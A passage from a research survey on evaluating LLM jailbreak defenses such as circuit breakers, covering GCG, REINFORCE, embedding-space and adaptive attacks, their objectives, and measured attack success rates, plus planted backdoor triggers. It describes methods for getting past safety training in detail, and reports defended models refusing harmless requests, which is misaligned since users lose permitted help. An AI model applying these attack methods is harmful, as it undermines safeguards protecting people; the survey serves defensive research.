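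Models without RR also sometimes give the target phrase and then refuse. Thompson and Sklar (2024) offer one explanation in *FLRT*. Their search kept finding the easy solution of putting part of the phrase in the prompt for the model to repeat, and Llama 2 was especially likely to return to refusing afterward.

A badly chosen target phrase can also make the search less efficient. In one example from Thompson and Sklar, Llama 3 was 500 million times more likely to begin its answer with "Here" than with "Sure". Both words were very improbable, but an attack that targets "Sure" has to raise the word's probability much more, and the resulting answer is no more harmful.

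An answer that starts well and then collapses is also hard to grade. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) warns that judges inflate the ASR when they count answers that only appear compliant. Such a judge would make RR look weaker than it is, since answers from a model with RR often still appear compliant.

### Three explanations and how to separate them

The low success rates could come from masked gradients, a poor attack objective or real protection. Weak token search can't explain all of them, because the embedding attack doesn't search over tokens and still succeeded only 9.6% of the time on Llama 3. According to Zou and colleagues, that attack uses the same loss as GCG, and the image attack is also optimized to produce a compliant opening. Both attacks avoid the difficulty of searching over discrete text, but their objective may still be poor.

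RR has none of the usual sources of masking, since it adds no rounding or randomness and the model remains a smooth network that an attacker can differentiate. Masking could still arise by accident. Zou and colleagues found that the internal vectors often become much longer once the circuit breaker takes effect. Language models rescale these vectors between layers, so a small change to a very long vector has less effect on the output, which might weaken the gradients. Zou and colleagues did not report testing this.

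An evaluator could detect masking by keeping the loss fixed and replacing the gradient search with one that uses only loss values. If the second search reached much lower losses with a similar amount of computation, the problem would lie in the gradients. The evaluator could detect a poor objective by keeping the search fixed and changing the loss. If the protection were real, well-designed attacks of both kinds would still fail or would need far more effort than on the original model.

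Most of the evidence so far comes from changing the objective.

### A different target and a different objective

Thompson and Sklar published the post *Breaking Circuit Breakers* in 2024, a few days after the company Gray Swan released the RR models. They argued that all of the original attacks depended on forcing a particular opening. This is true of the gradient attacks, but the table also includes human-written jailbreaks and translated requests, which do not optimize for any opening.

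They first changed the attack's target from the usual announcement of compliance to the first item of a numbered list of instructions. With this target, the attack broke the RR model, which they called "moderately vulnerable" to such changes. The list item already contains some of the harmful answer, so it commits the model to more than an announcement of compliance does.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter objected that Thompson and Sklar had tuned the target on a single request and tested it on the same request. The working attack also needed a person or a second model to write a plausible opening, and the commenter thought developers could easily train against such openings. One of the authors replied that the successful target was only the fourth they had tried, and doubted that the training would be easy, since there are so many possible openings and no model had come close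 to resisting all of them. The commenter then admitted that they didn't know how well such training would generalize.

The commenter also argued that if an attacker needed four times as many GCG runs per success, each with a hand-picked target, and still succeeded only sometimes, RR would be a very strong defense against GCG. Another commenter answered that robustness concerns the worst case, so a single success is informative. Both points are fair, because one successful attack disproves a claim that RR stops every attack but doesn't show how much harder RR makes attacks.

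Thompson and Sklar's second attack drops the target phrase for most of the answer. As *FLRT* explains, they fine-tune a copy of the model on 2,500 harmful examples until it no longer refuses, and have this copy write part of a harmful answer. They then search for a prompt that gives the original model the same internal states as the copy while it processes that answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_D=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big\lVert X_{\text{victim}}(\text{prompt},t_{1:i-1})-X_{\text{toxic}}(\text{request},t_{1:i-1})\big\rVert^2$$

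Here *t*₁ to *t*ₖ are the tokens of the harmful answer, and *X* is the internal state at a chosen layer. The fine-tuning changes only the first few layers, so the later layers of the two models are identical and their states are easy to compare. The loss covers a stretch of the answer instead of a stock opening, so a prompt that produces a compliant phrase followed by nonsense would score badly.

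The copy is used only to guide the search, and the finished attack is an ordinary text prompt. Thompson and Sklar accept that someone who has the weights and only wants harmful text could fine-tune the model without searching for prompts. They want the prompts for testing and training defenses.

*Breaking Circuit Breakers* reports that this attack easily broke the RR model, even when the prompt also had to be fluent. This result supports the view that the objective was at fault, but the comparison isn't controlled because Thompson and Sklar also improved the search. Their optimizer can insert and delete tokens as well as swap them, and it uses longer prompts than standard GCG.

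### The same search with a new loss

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* comes closer to a controlled test. It keeps GCG's suffix of 20 tokens, its 500 steps and its 512 candidates per step, and changes the loss. At each step the model produces several answers, a judge scores how harmful each one is, and the attack follows

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[R(y_i)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(y_j)\Big]\nabla\log P(y_i\mid x)$$

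where *R*(*y*ᵢ) is the score of answer *y*ᵢ. The bracket compares each answer with the average of the others. If one of four answers scores 1 and the rest score 0, the harmful answer gets a weight of 1 and each harmless answer gets −⅓. The search then favors prompts that make the harmful answer more likely and the harmless ones less likely. It can pursue any harmful answer the model is inclined to give, including one that opens with a refusal.

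On 200 HarmBench requests, the change had a large effect on the RR version of Llama 3.

| Objective | ASR, Llama 3 8B | ASR, Llama 3 8B with RR |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant opening | 35% | 2% |
| Judge's score of sampled answers | 73% | 23% |

The attack adds a prepared answer, usually a compliant phrase, to each set of samples so that the search has something harmful to start from. When the researchers instead used harmful answers from successful attacks on the original Llama 3, the ASR against RR reached 50%. That figure covers only the requests for which they had such an answer, so it isn't comparable with the 23%.

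Better targets also helped, but less than the new loss. AdvPrefix selects openings that the model is fairly likely to produce and that often lead to harmful answers. In a smaller test on the RR model, ordinary GCG with these openings had an ASR of 14%, compared with 50% for the new loss. This supports Thompson and Sklar's claim about targets with more than one request, and suggests that choosing a better opening solves only part of the problem.

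The results make a poor objective the best explanation for GCG's 2%, but they don't rule out masking. On the original Llama 3, the researchers also tried random token swaps and used the new loss only to pick the best one. This beat ordinary GCG by a large margin, so ranking the candidates properly can produce much of the improvement without the gradient. The same experiment on the RR model would show whether its gradients are useful.

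The 23% and 50% also warrant some caution. The attack used the same HarmBench judge for its reward and its final score, so it could have learned to exploit that judge's mistakes. The researchers saw no systematic problem in the examples they sampled, but note that the RR model often starts to stutter late in its answers, so an answer may count as harmful and still be less useful than one from the original model.

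### Evidence of real protection

RR does make some attacks much less successful. The new loss raised the ASR on the RR model to 23%, compared with 73% on the original model with the same search and number of steps. Part of the difference may disappear with more computation or better starting answers, as the 50% suggests.

*AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) tested a model that quickly generates many different suffixes. The suffixes succeeded on none of 100 requests to Llama 2 with RR, and on ten of 520 in a larger set. The paper suggests that the ten successful suffixes led to internal states unlike any in the circuit breaker set, which would fit the weaker protection Zou and colleagues saw on unfamiliar categories of harm. Since the generator produces gibberish suffixes, its low success rate is little evidence of how RR would handle fluent attacks or attacks designed for it.

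Best-of-*N* attacks, which send randomly altered versions of a request until one works, provide a different kind of evidence. John Hughes, who worked on such attacks, says that RR slightly changes how fast the success rate grows with the number of attempts. He calls this "some evidence" that RR does more than lower the initial success rate. A defense that only lowered the initial rate would leave that growth unchanged, and an attacker could offset it by multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor.

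Zou and colleagues also compared RR with a detector, a small classifier trained to recognize harmful internal states and stop the answer. They set it to reject about as many harmless requests as RR did. On Llama 3, the average ASR over five attacks was 32.6% for the original model, 6.8% with the detector and 3.1% with RR. The internal states therefore carry information about harm that both defenses use. But the attacks in this test were not designed to evade the detector, and Zou and colleagues warn that attackers can easily get around detectors of this kind.

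These findings are consistent with a defense that makes attacks harder without removing the harmful behavior. Later attacks reached 100% success, one in embedding space and another by Nasr and colleagues using reinforcement learning. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations and called the embedding attack an unrealistically strong threat model. The embedding result shows that RR had not erased the harmful answers, but it doesn't by itself show that a user could type a working jailbreak.

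### Refusals of harmless requests

A defense can also lower its ASR by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Zou and colleagues checked for this with 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Since an RR model may respond with nonsense instead of a refusal, they counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a standard refusal phrase or had abnormal perplexity. RR raised the refusal rate from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3. They considered this acceptable because Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6%.

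Thompson and Sklar's *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reports that Llama 3's refusal rate rose from 4% to 38.5% with RR on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. When a commenter asked why the two tests disagreed so much, one of the authors ran five models from 2024 on both, using 200 WildChat requests.

| Model | Refusals on WildChat | Refusals on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 4% |
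| Llama 3 8B with RR | 9% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 1.5% |

The WildChat result is reproducible, but the author read the refused requests and found that most had nothing to do with danger. For example, Claude often declined to write about copyrighted characters or asked for clarification. A low refusal rate on WildChat is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles harmless questions on sensitive subjects, which is where RR has its effect.

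The RR model seemed to react to individual words. It refused to help a person with Covid who wanted treatment "without breaking the law", and it refused to discuss a neighbor who dealt drugs. The training may encourage this, since Zou and colleagues apply the rerouting loss to the text of harmful requests as well as the answers. But individual words can't fully explain the refusals. A commenter pointed out that the model also rejects harmful requests in French and threats phrased as euphemisms.

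Another commenter questioned whether the refusals were a flaw, because many OR-Bench requests have suspicious wording that few real users would choose. The author replied that developers may draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests wherever they like, but that moving it is the easiest way to look robust. A model that refuses more borderline requests will block more attacks even if it is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so an improvement in ASR is less impressive when the line has also moved.

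In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same drawback in three models. They retrained each model with RR on harmful multi-turn conversations and compared RR with their own method. The table gives the share of harmless OR-Bench requests that each version refused.

| Model | Original | RR | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8.0% | 36.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.7% | 34.0% | 5.3% |
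| Mistral 7B | 4.3% | 55.0% | 10.3% |

Common capability tests did not reveal the problem. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the Llama 3 model's score fell only from 68.3% to 67.7%, while its refusals on OR-Bench more than quadrupled.

### Later methods

Lu and colleagues found that, in the RR models they examined, the internal states for harmless but sensitive questions lay among those for harmful ones. They attribute the refusals to this overlap, since rerouting disrupted both. X-Boundary adds harmless but sensitive questions to the retain set and uses a third loss to separate their states from the states for refusals.

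On Llama 3, X-Boundary refused far fewer harmless requests than the retrained RR model, but its ASR against three multi-turn attacks was nearly the same. On Qwen2.5 and Mistral, X-Boundary's ASR was one to four percentage points higher than RR's. Most of RR's extra refusals therefore contributed little to its robustness against those attacks. However, on PHTest, another set of harmless requests, X-Boundary still refused 28.7% on Llama 3, about twice as many as the original model.

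*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) addresses RR's incoherent output. Like RR, it pushes the model's internal states away from harmful ones, but it adds a loss that pulls them toward safe states, including those that accompany a refusal. The model then learns to refuse consistently where RR may produce random text. A clear refusal is better for users and easier to grade than an answer that becomes incoherent partway through.

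Researchers still use RR as a standard of comparison. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which tries to preserve a model's refusals during later fine-tuning, and *BarrierSteer* (2026), which corrects internal states during generation, both include it as a baseline. Beating RR against ordinary GCG is weak evidence that a new method is robust, because GCG's usual objective barely works on RR. The same caution applies to detectors that read internal states. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) raised the ASR against one such detector from the reported 0% under standard GCG to as much as 53.4% by adding the detector's own rule to the attack's objective.

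## Attacks in embedding space

An embedding-space attack optimizes the vectors that enter a language model, even if no text could produce them. It avoids searching over tokens, so a defense that only makes that search harder should not stop it. Zou and colleagues tested representation rerouting (RR) with such an attack and found a low success rate, which suggested that the defense did more than hinder the token search. A second evaluation in 2024 reached a 100% success rate.

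### How the attack works

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, leave the model's weights unchanged and append a block of adjustable vectors to the embeddings of a harmful request. They then repeat the update

$$e^{t+1}=e^{t}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{e}\,\mathcal{L}(F(x\,\Vert\,e^{t}),\,y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the embedded request, *e*ᵗ is the block of vectors after *t* steps, and ∥ joins the two. *F* is the model, *y* is a compliant opening for the answer, and 𝓛 is a loss that falls as the opening becomes more likely. The attack has the same target-string objective as GCG, but it updates every number in the block at each step, while GCG changes one token. The vectors may move any distance because the aim is to find the model's worst behavior.

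Schwinn and colleagues tried four kinds of gradient descent and found this one, signed gradient descent, the most stable. Ordinary gradient descent moves each number in proportion to its slope, so it takes tiny steps when the slopes are tiny and overshoots when they are large. The signed version uses only the direction of each slope and moves each number by α.

The embedding-space attack succeeded on every HarmBench request tested against five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three of them ordinary models and two RR models. It also had a 100% success rate against Llama 3 70B. On the five smaller models, it took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average, while the text attacks it was compared with took about 200 to 2,200 seconds.

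On all the models examined, the answers had lower perplexity under attack than without it, so the text was fluent even though the attack vectors match no words. Schwinn and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct.

### Who can use it

Users of a chat service can submit only text, but anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can also give it embedding vectors directly. The attack then runs on the attacker's own computer, where no filter or account ban can stop it.

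Someone with access to a model's weights could also remove its safety training by fine-tuning. In one comparison on Llama 2, 50 steps of fine-tuning produced an attack success rate of 88.8% on new requests. Schwinn and colleagues instead optimized a single block of embedding vectors on half of the requests and reused it on the other half. This attack matched the fine-tuned model's success rate after nine steps, reached 91.6% after 20, and needed less memory than fine-tuning.

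Turning the vectors back into text is harder. Schwinn and colleagues replaced each vector with its nearest real token and found, as earlier researchers had, that the result did not work as a jailbreak. They had more success using the vectors to disable Llama 2's refusals and then asking the model to write jailbreaks in ordinary language, 200 for each request. These jailbreaks had an ASR of 43.6%, while the same model without the vectors generally declined to write any. The vectors can therefore help an attacker produce text prompts, though each success takes many attempts.

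### What the attack reveals about text search

Every text prompt is also a sequence of embeddings, so text prompts are a small subset of the inputs that an embedding attack can reach. If *T* is the set of embedding sequences that match real tokens, *E* is the set of all sequences of the same length, and *h* measures how harmful the answer is, then

$$\max_{e\in T} h(e)\;\le\;\max_{e\in E} h(e)$$

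An attacker who chooses 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 300 bits of freedom, while one who chooses 20 embedding vectors of 3,584 numbers each, stored at 16 bits per number, has more than a million.

If GCG fails against a model but an embedding attack with the same target phrase succeeds, the model can still produce the harmful answer, its gradients are usable and the objective is good enough. GCG must have failed because it is restricted to real tokens. Either its search missed a working prompt or none exists, and the experiment can't show which.

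The embedding attack may fail too, as it mostly did in the original test of RR. The evaluator still has to check for masked gradients, a poor objective and a badly tuned optimizer before concluding that the defense is robust.

### A second test of the RR models

In the original RR evaluation, Zou and colleagues reported that their embedding attack succeeded 92.1% of the time on Mistral 7B without RR and 80.4% on Llama 3 8B without RR. These rates suggest that the attack was weak, because an attacker with unlimited control of the input should do better against a model with no special defense.

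In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) made three changes to the attack. They replaced ordinary gradient descent with the signed version, started the search from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of the letter "x", and judged several answers per request. They used the original learning rate, code and judge, and did no further tuning.

| Attack | Mistral 7B with RR | Llama 3 8B with RR |
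|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with up to 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

Schwinn and Geisler changed the optimizer because they noticed that the original attack was very sensitive to its learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The original attack searched poorly for harmful inputs that did exist. The gradients pointed toward those inputs, since the signed version found them using the directions of the same gradients. If RR made the gradients unusually small or uneven, that would be a mild form of gradient masking. But poor tuning could also explain the sensitivity, and is more likely because the original attack was also weak against undefended models.

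Schwinn and Geisler changed the starting point to address a different problem. When the search began from a row of "x" tokens, the models produced the target phrase and then went on writing "x". The fault was in the objective, which rewarded the target phrase but not a harmful answer after it. They kept this objective but began the search from a sentence that asks the model to cooperate. Many different vectors can produce the target phrase, and the search tends to end near where it began, so the new starting point presumably led to vectors that also encouraged a useful continuation.

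An experiment in *Soft Prompt Threats* suggests that an attack with a poor objective can do worse when it has more vectors to adjust. Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 2 trained to forget the Harry Potter books, trying to make it answer questions about them. When they optimized a separate attack for each question, one adjustable vector recovered 25.5% of the answers, but 20 vectors recovered only 20%. They concluded that the attack tends to overfit its target phrase.

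Together, the new optimizer and starting point multiplied the ASR by about four on Mistral and five on Llama 3 without increasing the computation the attack needs. Schwinn and Geisler don't report the two changes separately, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

### Twenty chances per request

The last row of the table also uses a different measure of success. The attack generated an answer after every five steps, up to 20 answers for each request, and counted the request as broken if any of them was harmful. If each answer independently has a probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one success in 20 is

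$$1-(1-p)^{20}$$

For *p* = 0.2 this is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. An attack that fails four times out of five would therefore score almost perfectly. Even *p* = 0.05 would give 64%.

The answers in this experiment were not independent, because they came from successive stages of a single search. Neighboring stages have similar vectors, so repetition could be less useful than the formula implies. Taking answers from several stages could also help, because an early answer may come from vectors that have not yet overfitted the target phrase.

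The jump from about 50% to 100% still shows that no request in the test was immune. If half of the requests had been breakable every time and the other half never, repetition would have left the ASR at 50%. But 100% doesn't mean that a typical attempt succeeds, and it isn't directly comparable with the original 9.6%, because the original attack got only one answer per request. Running that attack with 20 answers per request would show how much of the increase came from repetition alone.

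In the Harry Potter experiment, repeated sampling alone found almost as many correct answers as the best embedding attack. The altered model answered 3.6% of the questions correctly when asked once. The best embedding attack raised this to 30.9%, counting a question as answered if any of 20 attempts was right. Sampling 100 varied answers per question, with no attack on the embeddings, reached 27.8%.

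Counting an attack as successful if any of its attempts succeeds is reasonable here, since someone who holds the weights can generate 20 answers in seconds and keep the best one. But it should then be compared with other attacks that get the same number of attempts.

More answers give the judge more chances to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one, so Schwinn and Geisler checked its verdicts by hand. Among 20 random answers, they found one that the judge had wrongly counted as harmful, although other answers to the same request were harmful. Among 20 answers that the judge had passed as harmless, they found three that were harmful. They conclude that the judge probably did not inflate the ASR.

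The check supports that conclusion, but the sample is small and favors requests that were easy to break. A request with 15 harmful answers is far more likely to appear in a random sample of answers than a request with only one, where a single false alarm would distort the count most. Reading at least one flagged answer for every request would have resolved this uncertainty.

### A test that ordinary models also fail

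The same attack had a 100% success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, none of which had RR. Its success against RR refutes the claim that RR resists embedding attacks, but the attack can't rank RR against ordinary safety training, because every model gets the same score. Schwinn and Geisler call such attacks an unrealistically strong threat model for models behind a commercial service, but recommend them as a sanity check on claims of unusually high robustness.

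The work an attack takes would be a finer measure. *Soft Prompt Threats* allowed 2,000 steps against the two RR models and 200 against the others, which suggests that RR sometimes made the search longer. But the average times were similar, at 1.3 and 1.4 seconds with RR and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds without it. Most attacks on the RR models therefore presumably ended early. A single block of vectors optimized on half of the requests also broke the RR models on 97.5% and 96.3% of the other half, slightly more than the 91.6% for Llama 2. RR seems to have offered little protection in embedding space, though these figures don't measure the risk from text prompts.

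### Restricted attacks and instruction representations

When Easley and Farquhar (2025) tested a new defense in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, they also found that embedding attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods" unless the evaluator restricts them. They therefore weakened the attack enough to reveal differences between defenses.

Their defense, LIRA, changes how a model represents a harmful instruction instead of training it only to respond differently. The training data pairs a request that gets past the model's refusals with a plain version that the model refuses. LIRA then trains the model to react to the first as the original model reacted to the second:

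$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(m,b,r)\in C}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{0}(b,r)\,\Vert\,f(m,r)\big)$$

*C* is the set of training examples, *m* is the disguised request, *b* is the plain request and *r* is the refusal. *f*₀ is the original model and *f* is the model being trained. KL divergence measures how much their predictions for the refusal's tokens differ. A second loss keeps the model's behavior on ordinary requests unchanged. LIRA blocks the gradients that arise directly from the answer's tokens, so the updates mostly change how the model processes the instruction.

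A stronger version, AdLIRA, alternates between training the middle third of the model's layers to defend against attacks and training the first third to produce internal states that get past the defense.

Easley and Farquhar could limit what share of the numbers in each embedding the test attack changed, from one thirty-second to all of them. They also set to zero any gradient value below a threshold, which was 0.000002 for the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. Limiting how far the attack could move each embedding, as is usual for images, would not have helped, because successful unrestricted attacks hardly changed the embeddings' length or direction.

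The first three columns of results below are for attackers who could set every number in the embeddings but were still subject to the threshold. The last column is for PEZ, which produces real tokens. Easley and Farquhar strengthened PEZ by allowing it 60 adjustable tokens, 5,000 steps and up to ten attempts per request.

| Defense | Embedding attack, Gemma 2 2B | Embedding attack, Gemma 2 9B | Embedding attack, Llama 3.1 8B | Text attack (PEZ), Gemma 2 9B |
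|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 86.9% | 95.3% | 93.8% | 57.1% |
| RR | 52.3% | 93.7% | 65.6% | 22.2% |
| LIRA | 18.1% | 75.0% | 40.6% | 19.0% |
| AdLIRA | 9.6% | 49.2% | 28.1% | 1.5% |

AdLIRA did best throughout. The two larger models trained with it refused none of the harmless test requests, and their general knowledge scores changed little, but Gemma 2 2B's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell by 5.9 points.

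The Gemma 2 9B columns also show that embedding results are a poor guide to text attacks. RR barely changed the success rate of the embedding attack, but it cut that of the text attack by more than half. RR looked much worse than LIRA against the embedding attack, while the two were about equal against the text attack.

The gradient threshold makes the embedding results hard to interpret because it discards small slopes. A defense that shrinks a model's gradients would look more robust in this test even if harmful inputs were just as close as before. Gradient masking causes the same error, but here the evaluator introduces it. Easley and Farquhar say the restrictions limit how much information the attacker can put into the input, which is a sensible aim. Setting the threshold relative to each model's typical slope would show whether LIRA's advantage is real. The threshold for Gemma 2 2B was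 also five times higher than for the 9B model, which may explain part of the lower success rates in the first column.

The text results are also limited. Easley and Farquhar left out attacks that reword the request because they found that the successful ones usually softened it into something less useful. AdLIRA's 1.5% result therefore applies to one strengthened token search, not to jailbreaks in ordinary language.

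### Adversarial training with continuous attacks

Embedding attacks are fast, which also makes them useful to defenders. Adversarial training needs new attacks at every step, and GCG is too slow to supply them. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, generate the attacks in embedding space instead. One training example then takes 20 passes through the model, about 128 times fewer than in the GCG-based training of Mazeika and colleagues.

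The method, called CAT, minimizes

$$-\log f(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log f(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f(y_u\mid x_u)$$

where *x* is a harmful request, *y* is a refusal and *ŷ* is a harmful answer. The attack δ shifts each token's embedding by a small amount, chosen to make *ŷ* as likely as possible. For Mistral 7B, the limit on the shift was 5% of the average length of an embedding. The first two terms make the refusal more likely under attack and the harmful answer less likely. The third uses ordinary conversations (*x*ᵤ, *y*ᵤ) to keep the model useful. A variant, CAPO, omits the conversations and measures changes against the original model's probabilities.

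Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether resistance to these small shifts would carry over to text. They used 40 HarmBench requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | Original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3 Mini | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3 Mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2B | Original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
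| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |

The protection carried over well to GCG. In a control experiment, the same fine-tuning without attacks lowered GCG's success on Gemma by only 2.5 points, which indicates that the attacks during training were responsible. The protection carried over less reliably to PAIR, which rewrites the whole request. CAT didn't change PAIR's success rate on Phi-3 and lowered it only slightly on Mistral. Training against small shifts around the words of one request doesn't seem to protect against the same request in very different words.

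Xhonneux and colleagues describe the CAPO version of Phi-3 as fully robust to all the attacks they ran, but one attack in their own results succeeded 17.5% of the time, down from 85% on the original model. That attack puts 64 invented examples of compliance before the request. For attacks that never succeeded in 40 requests, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%.

They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that the faster continuous attacks could replace GCG as a test. The evidence is thin because the reported p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four data points, all variants of one Gemma model. Both losses also measure the probability of a chosen harmful opening, so the correlation is not evidence about attacks with other objectives.

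Xhonneux and colleagues checked for gradient masking more carefully than the original test of RR did. When they removed the limit on the size of the embedding shift, the attack broke every model they had trained and the loss fell to zero, so the gradients were still usable. They claim robustness only to small shifts and to the text attacks they tested, which the unlimited attack doesn't contradict.

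The training made the models somewhat less useful. With CAT, Mistral's score on the conversation test MT-Bench fell from 6.74 to 5.81 and Gemma's from 5.76 to 4.64. RR had lowered Mistral's score by less than a tenth of a point. Some models also learned to react to the style of the training requests, which were mostly commands. The model trained by Mazeika and colleagues refused to tell a story when ordered to but agreed when asked politely. It answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless commands, compared with 65% for Phi-3 with CAT, 90% for Phi-3 with CAPO and 95% to 100% for the other models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained.

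Later research has continued to use continuous attacks mainly because they take less computation. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) cites the computation needed to find strong jailbreak prompts as the reason to train on altered embeddings. Easley and Farquhar are more skeptical of methods that limit the attacker to a fixed distance from the original vectors, since that limit may not match what real prompts can do to a model. PAIR's 77.5% success rate on Mistral after CAT is consistent with that concern.

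## Adaptive attacks across many defenses

An embedding attack can show that a defended model can still produce harmful answers, but most users can only send the model text. Since 2024, researchers have built adaptive attacks that search over ordinary text and need no gradients. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it targets.

### Random search and a model trained against GCG

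Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, combined a hand-written prompt with a random search. The prompt surrounds the harmful request with rules about how the model should answer, and the search modifies a 25-token suffix. Each step changes a few neighboring tokens at a random position and keeps the change if it makes the answer more likely to start with one chosen compliant word. The attacker needs the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights. The search was limited to 10,000 steps and ten restarts, but one run was usually enough.

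Zou, Wang and colleagues had rejected a one-word target for GCG as too loose. Such a target presumably works here because the rules already specify what should follow.

On Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023, the prompt alone succeeded on none of 50 harmful requests. Adding random search raised the attack success rate (ASR) to 50%, close to the 54% that GCG, which uses gradients, had reached on the same requests. Starting the search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request raised the ASR to 100%.

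That method failed on R2D2, the model that Mazeika and colleagues trained to resist GCG. They kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and improved eight of them with five GCG steps at each training iteration, so the model was continually trained on new attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues then replaced the rules with a prompt containing an example of a harmful answer for the model to imitate.

| Attack on R2D2 | ASR |
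|---|---|
| GCG | 6% |
| PAIR | 48% |
| TAP, another attack that uses a language model to write prompts | 61% |
| Prompt with rules | 8% |
| Prompt with rules, random search and reused suffixes | 12% |
| Prompt with an example | 90% |
| Prompt with an example and random search | 100% |

The first three rows come from HarmBench, which used different requests and a different judge, but those differences can't account for the gap between 6% and 90%. Masked gradients aren't the main explanation either, because random search uses no gradients and still reached only 12% with the first prompt. The new prompt reached 90% without any search. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose it because R2D2 had learned to refuse one format, a request followed by an adversarial suffix.

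R2D2's 6% therefore shows resistance to prompts that look like GCG's, and an evaluator who tested only suffixes would have used too narrow a threat model. Mazeika and colleagues also tested other attacks. Because R2D2 did less well against some of these, they suggested that future training might need several kinds of attack.

No single prompt worked on every model. The prompt with an example was less effective on Llama 2, and the prompt with rules failed completely on GPT-4o. A version rewritten for GPT-4o reached a 72% success rate, and 100% with random search. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that testing with even a large set of fixed attacks, such as HarmBench's, can greatly overestimate robustness.

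The way a company offers its model can also deprive an attacker of the signal that guides a search. Anthropic did not provide token probabilities for its Claude models, so random search had no score to improve. Suffixes optimized on GPT-4 had an ASR of 0% against Claude 3 Opus, but an attack using prefilling, which Anthropic's service allowed, reached 100%. Hiding the probabilities had an effect much like gradient masking, since it stopped one search and left the weakness in place.

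A 2024 competition provided a rare check on how much random search misses, because the organizers knew a solution for every model. They had planted a different secret trigger in each of five copies of Llama 2 7B. A scoring model rated the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues won by limiting the search to tokens whose embeddings differed by an unusual amount between the copies.

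| | Total for five models | Model 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 12.66 | 2.78 |
| Trigger found by random search | −30.22 | −6.30 |
| Planted trigger | −37.48 | −11.96 |

The search achieved about 86% of the possible drop overall but only 62% on the first model. Even the best-performing method missed a much stronger trigger that was known to exist, so a failed random search is also limited evidence of robustness.

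### Four versions of one procedure

Nasr and colleagues applied adaptive attacks to twelve defenses in October 2025 and published the work at USENIX Security in 2026. They describe all their attacks as one loop, in which the attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores them, selects the most promising and updates whatever produces the next candidates. The gradient version of this loop is GCG as originally published, which requires white-box access.

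The reinforcement-learning version uses a language model without safety training as the attacker. It proposes a prompt, receives the defended system's answer and a score, and tries again, for five rounds per session. After 32 sessions on a test case, the algorithm updates the attacker's weights to make the better attempts more likely. The attacker also receives the methods section of the paper describing the defense. For representation rerouting (RR), the score combined the probability of a harmful target text with the output of HarmBench's classifier. The attack on RR requires black-box access that includes the defended model's token probabilities, but not its gradients.

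In the search version, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites past attempts into eight new candidates at a time. The attack keeps strong candidates of different lengths and styles, which makes it less likely to settle on one idea too early. Nasr and colleagues found that scoring attempts only as success or failure gave the search no measure of progress, so a second model rates each attempt from 1 to 10. This rating serves the same purpose as the smooth function an attacker substitutes for a yes-or-no step in a defense. The search can run on finished outputs alone, although against detectors it also received their confidence scores.

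In the human version, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They submitted text to AI agents and could see what the agents did, but not the models' weights or probabilities.

### Results for the twelve defenses

Nasr and colleagues attacked each defense with the methods they expected to work best. Only RR and RPO are designed to stop jailbreaks. RPO does this by adding an optimized protective instruction to the prompt. The other ten tests covered prompt injection, mostly in AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an agent handles messages, travel and office work.

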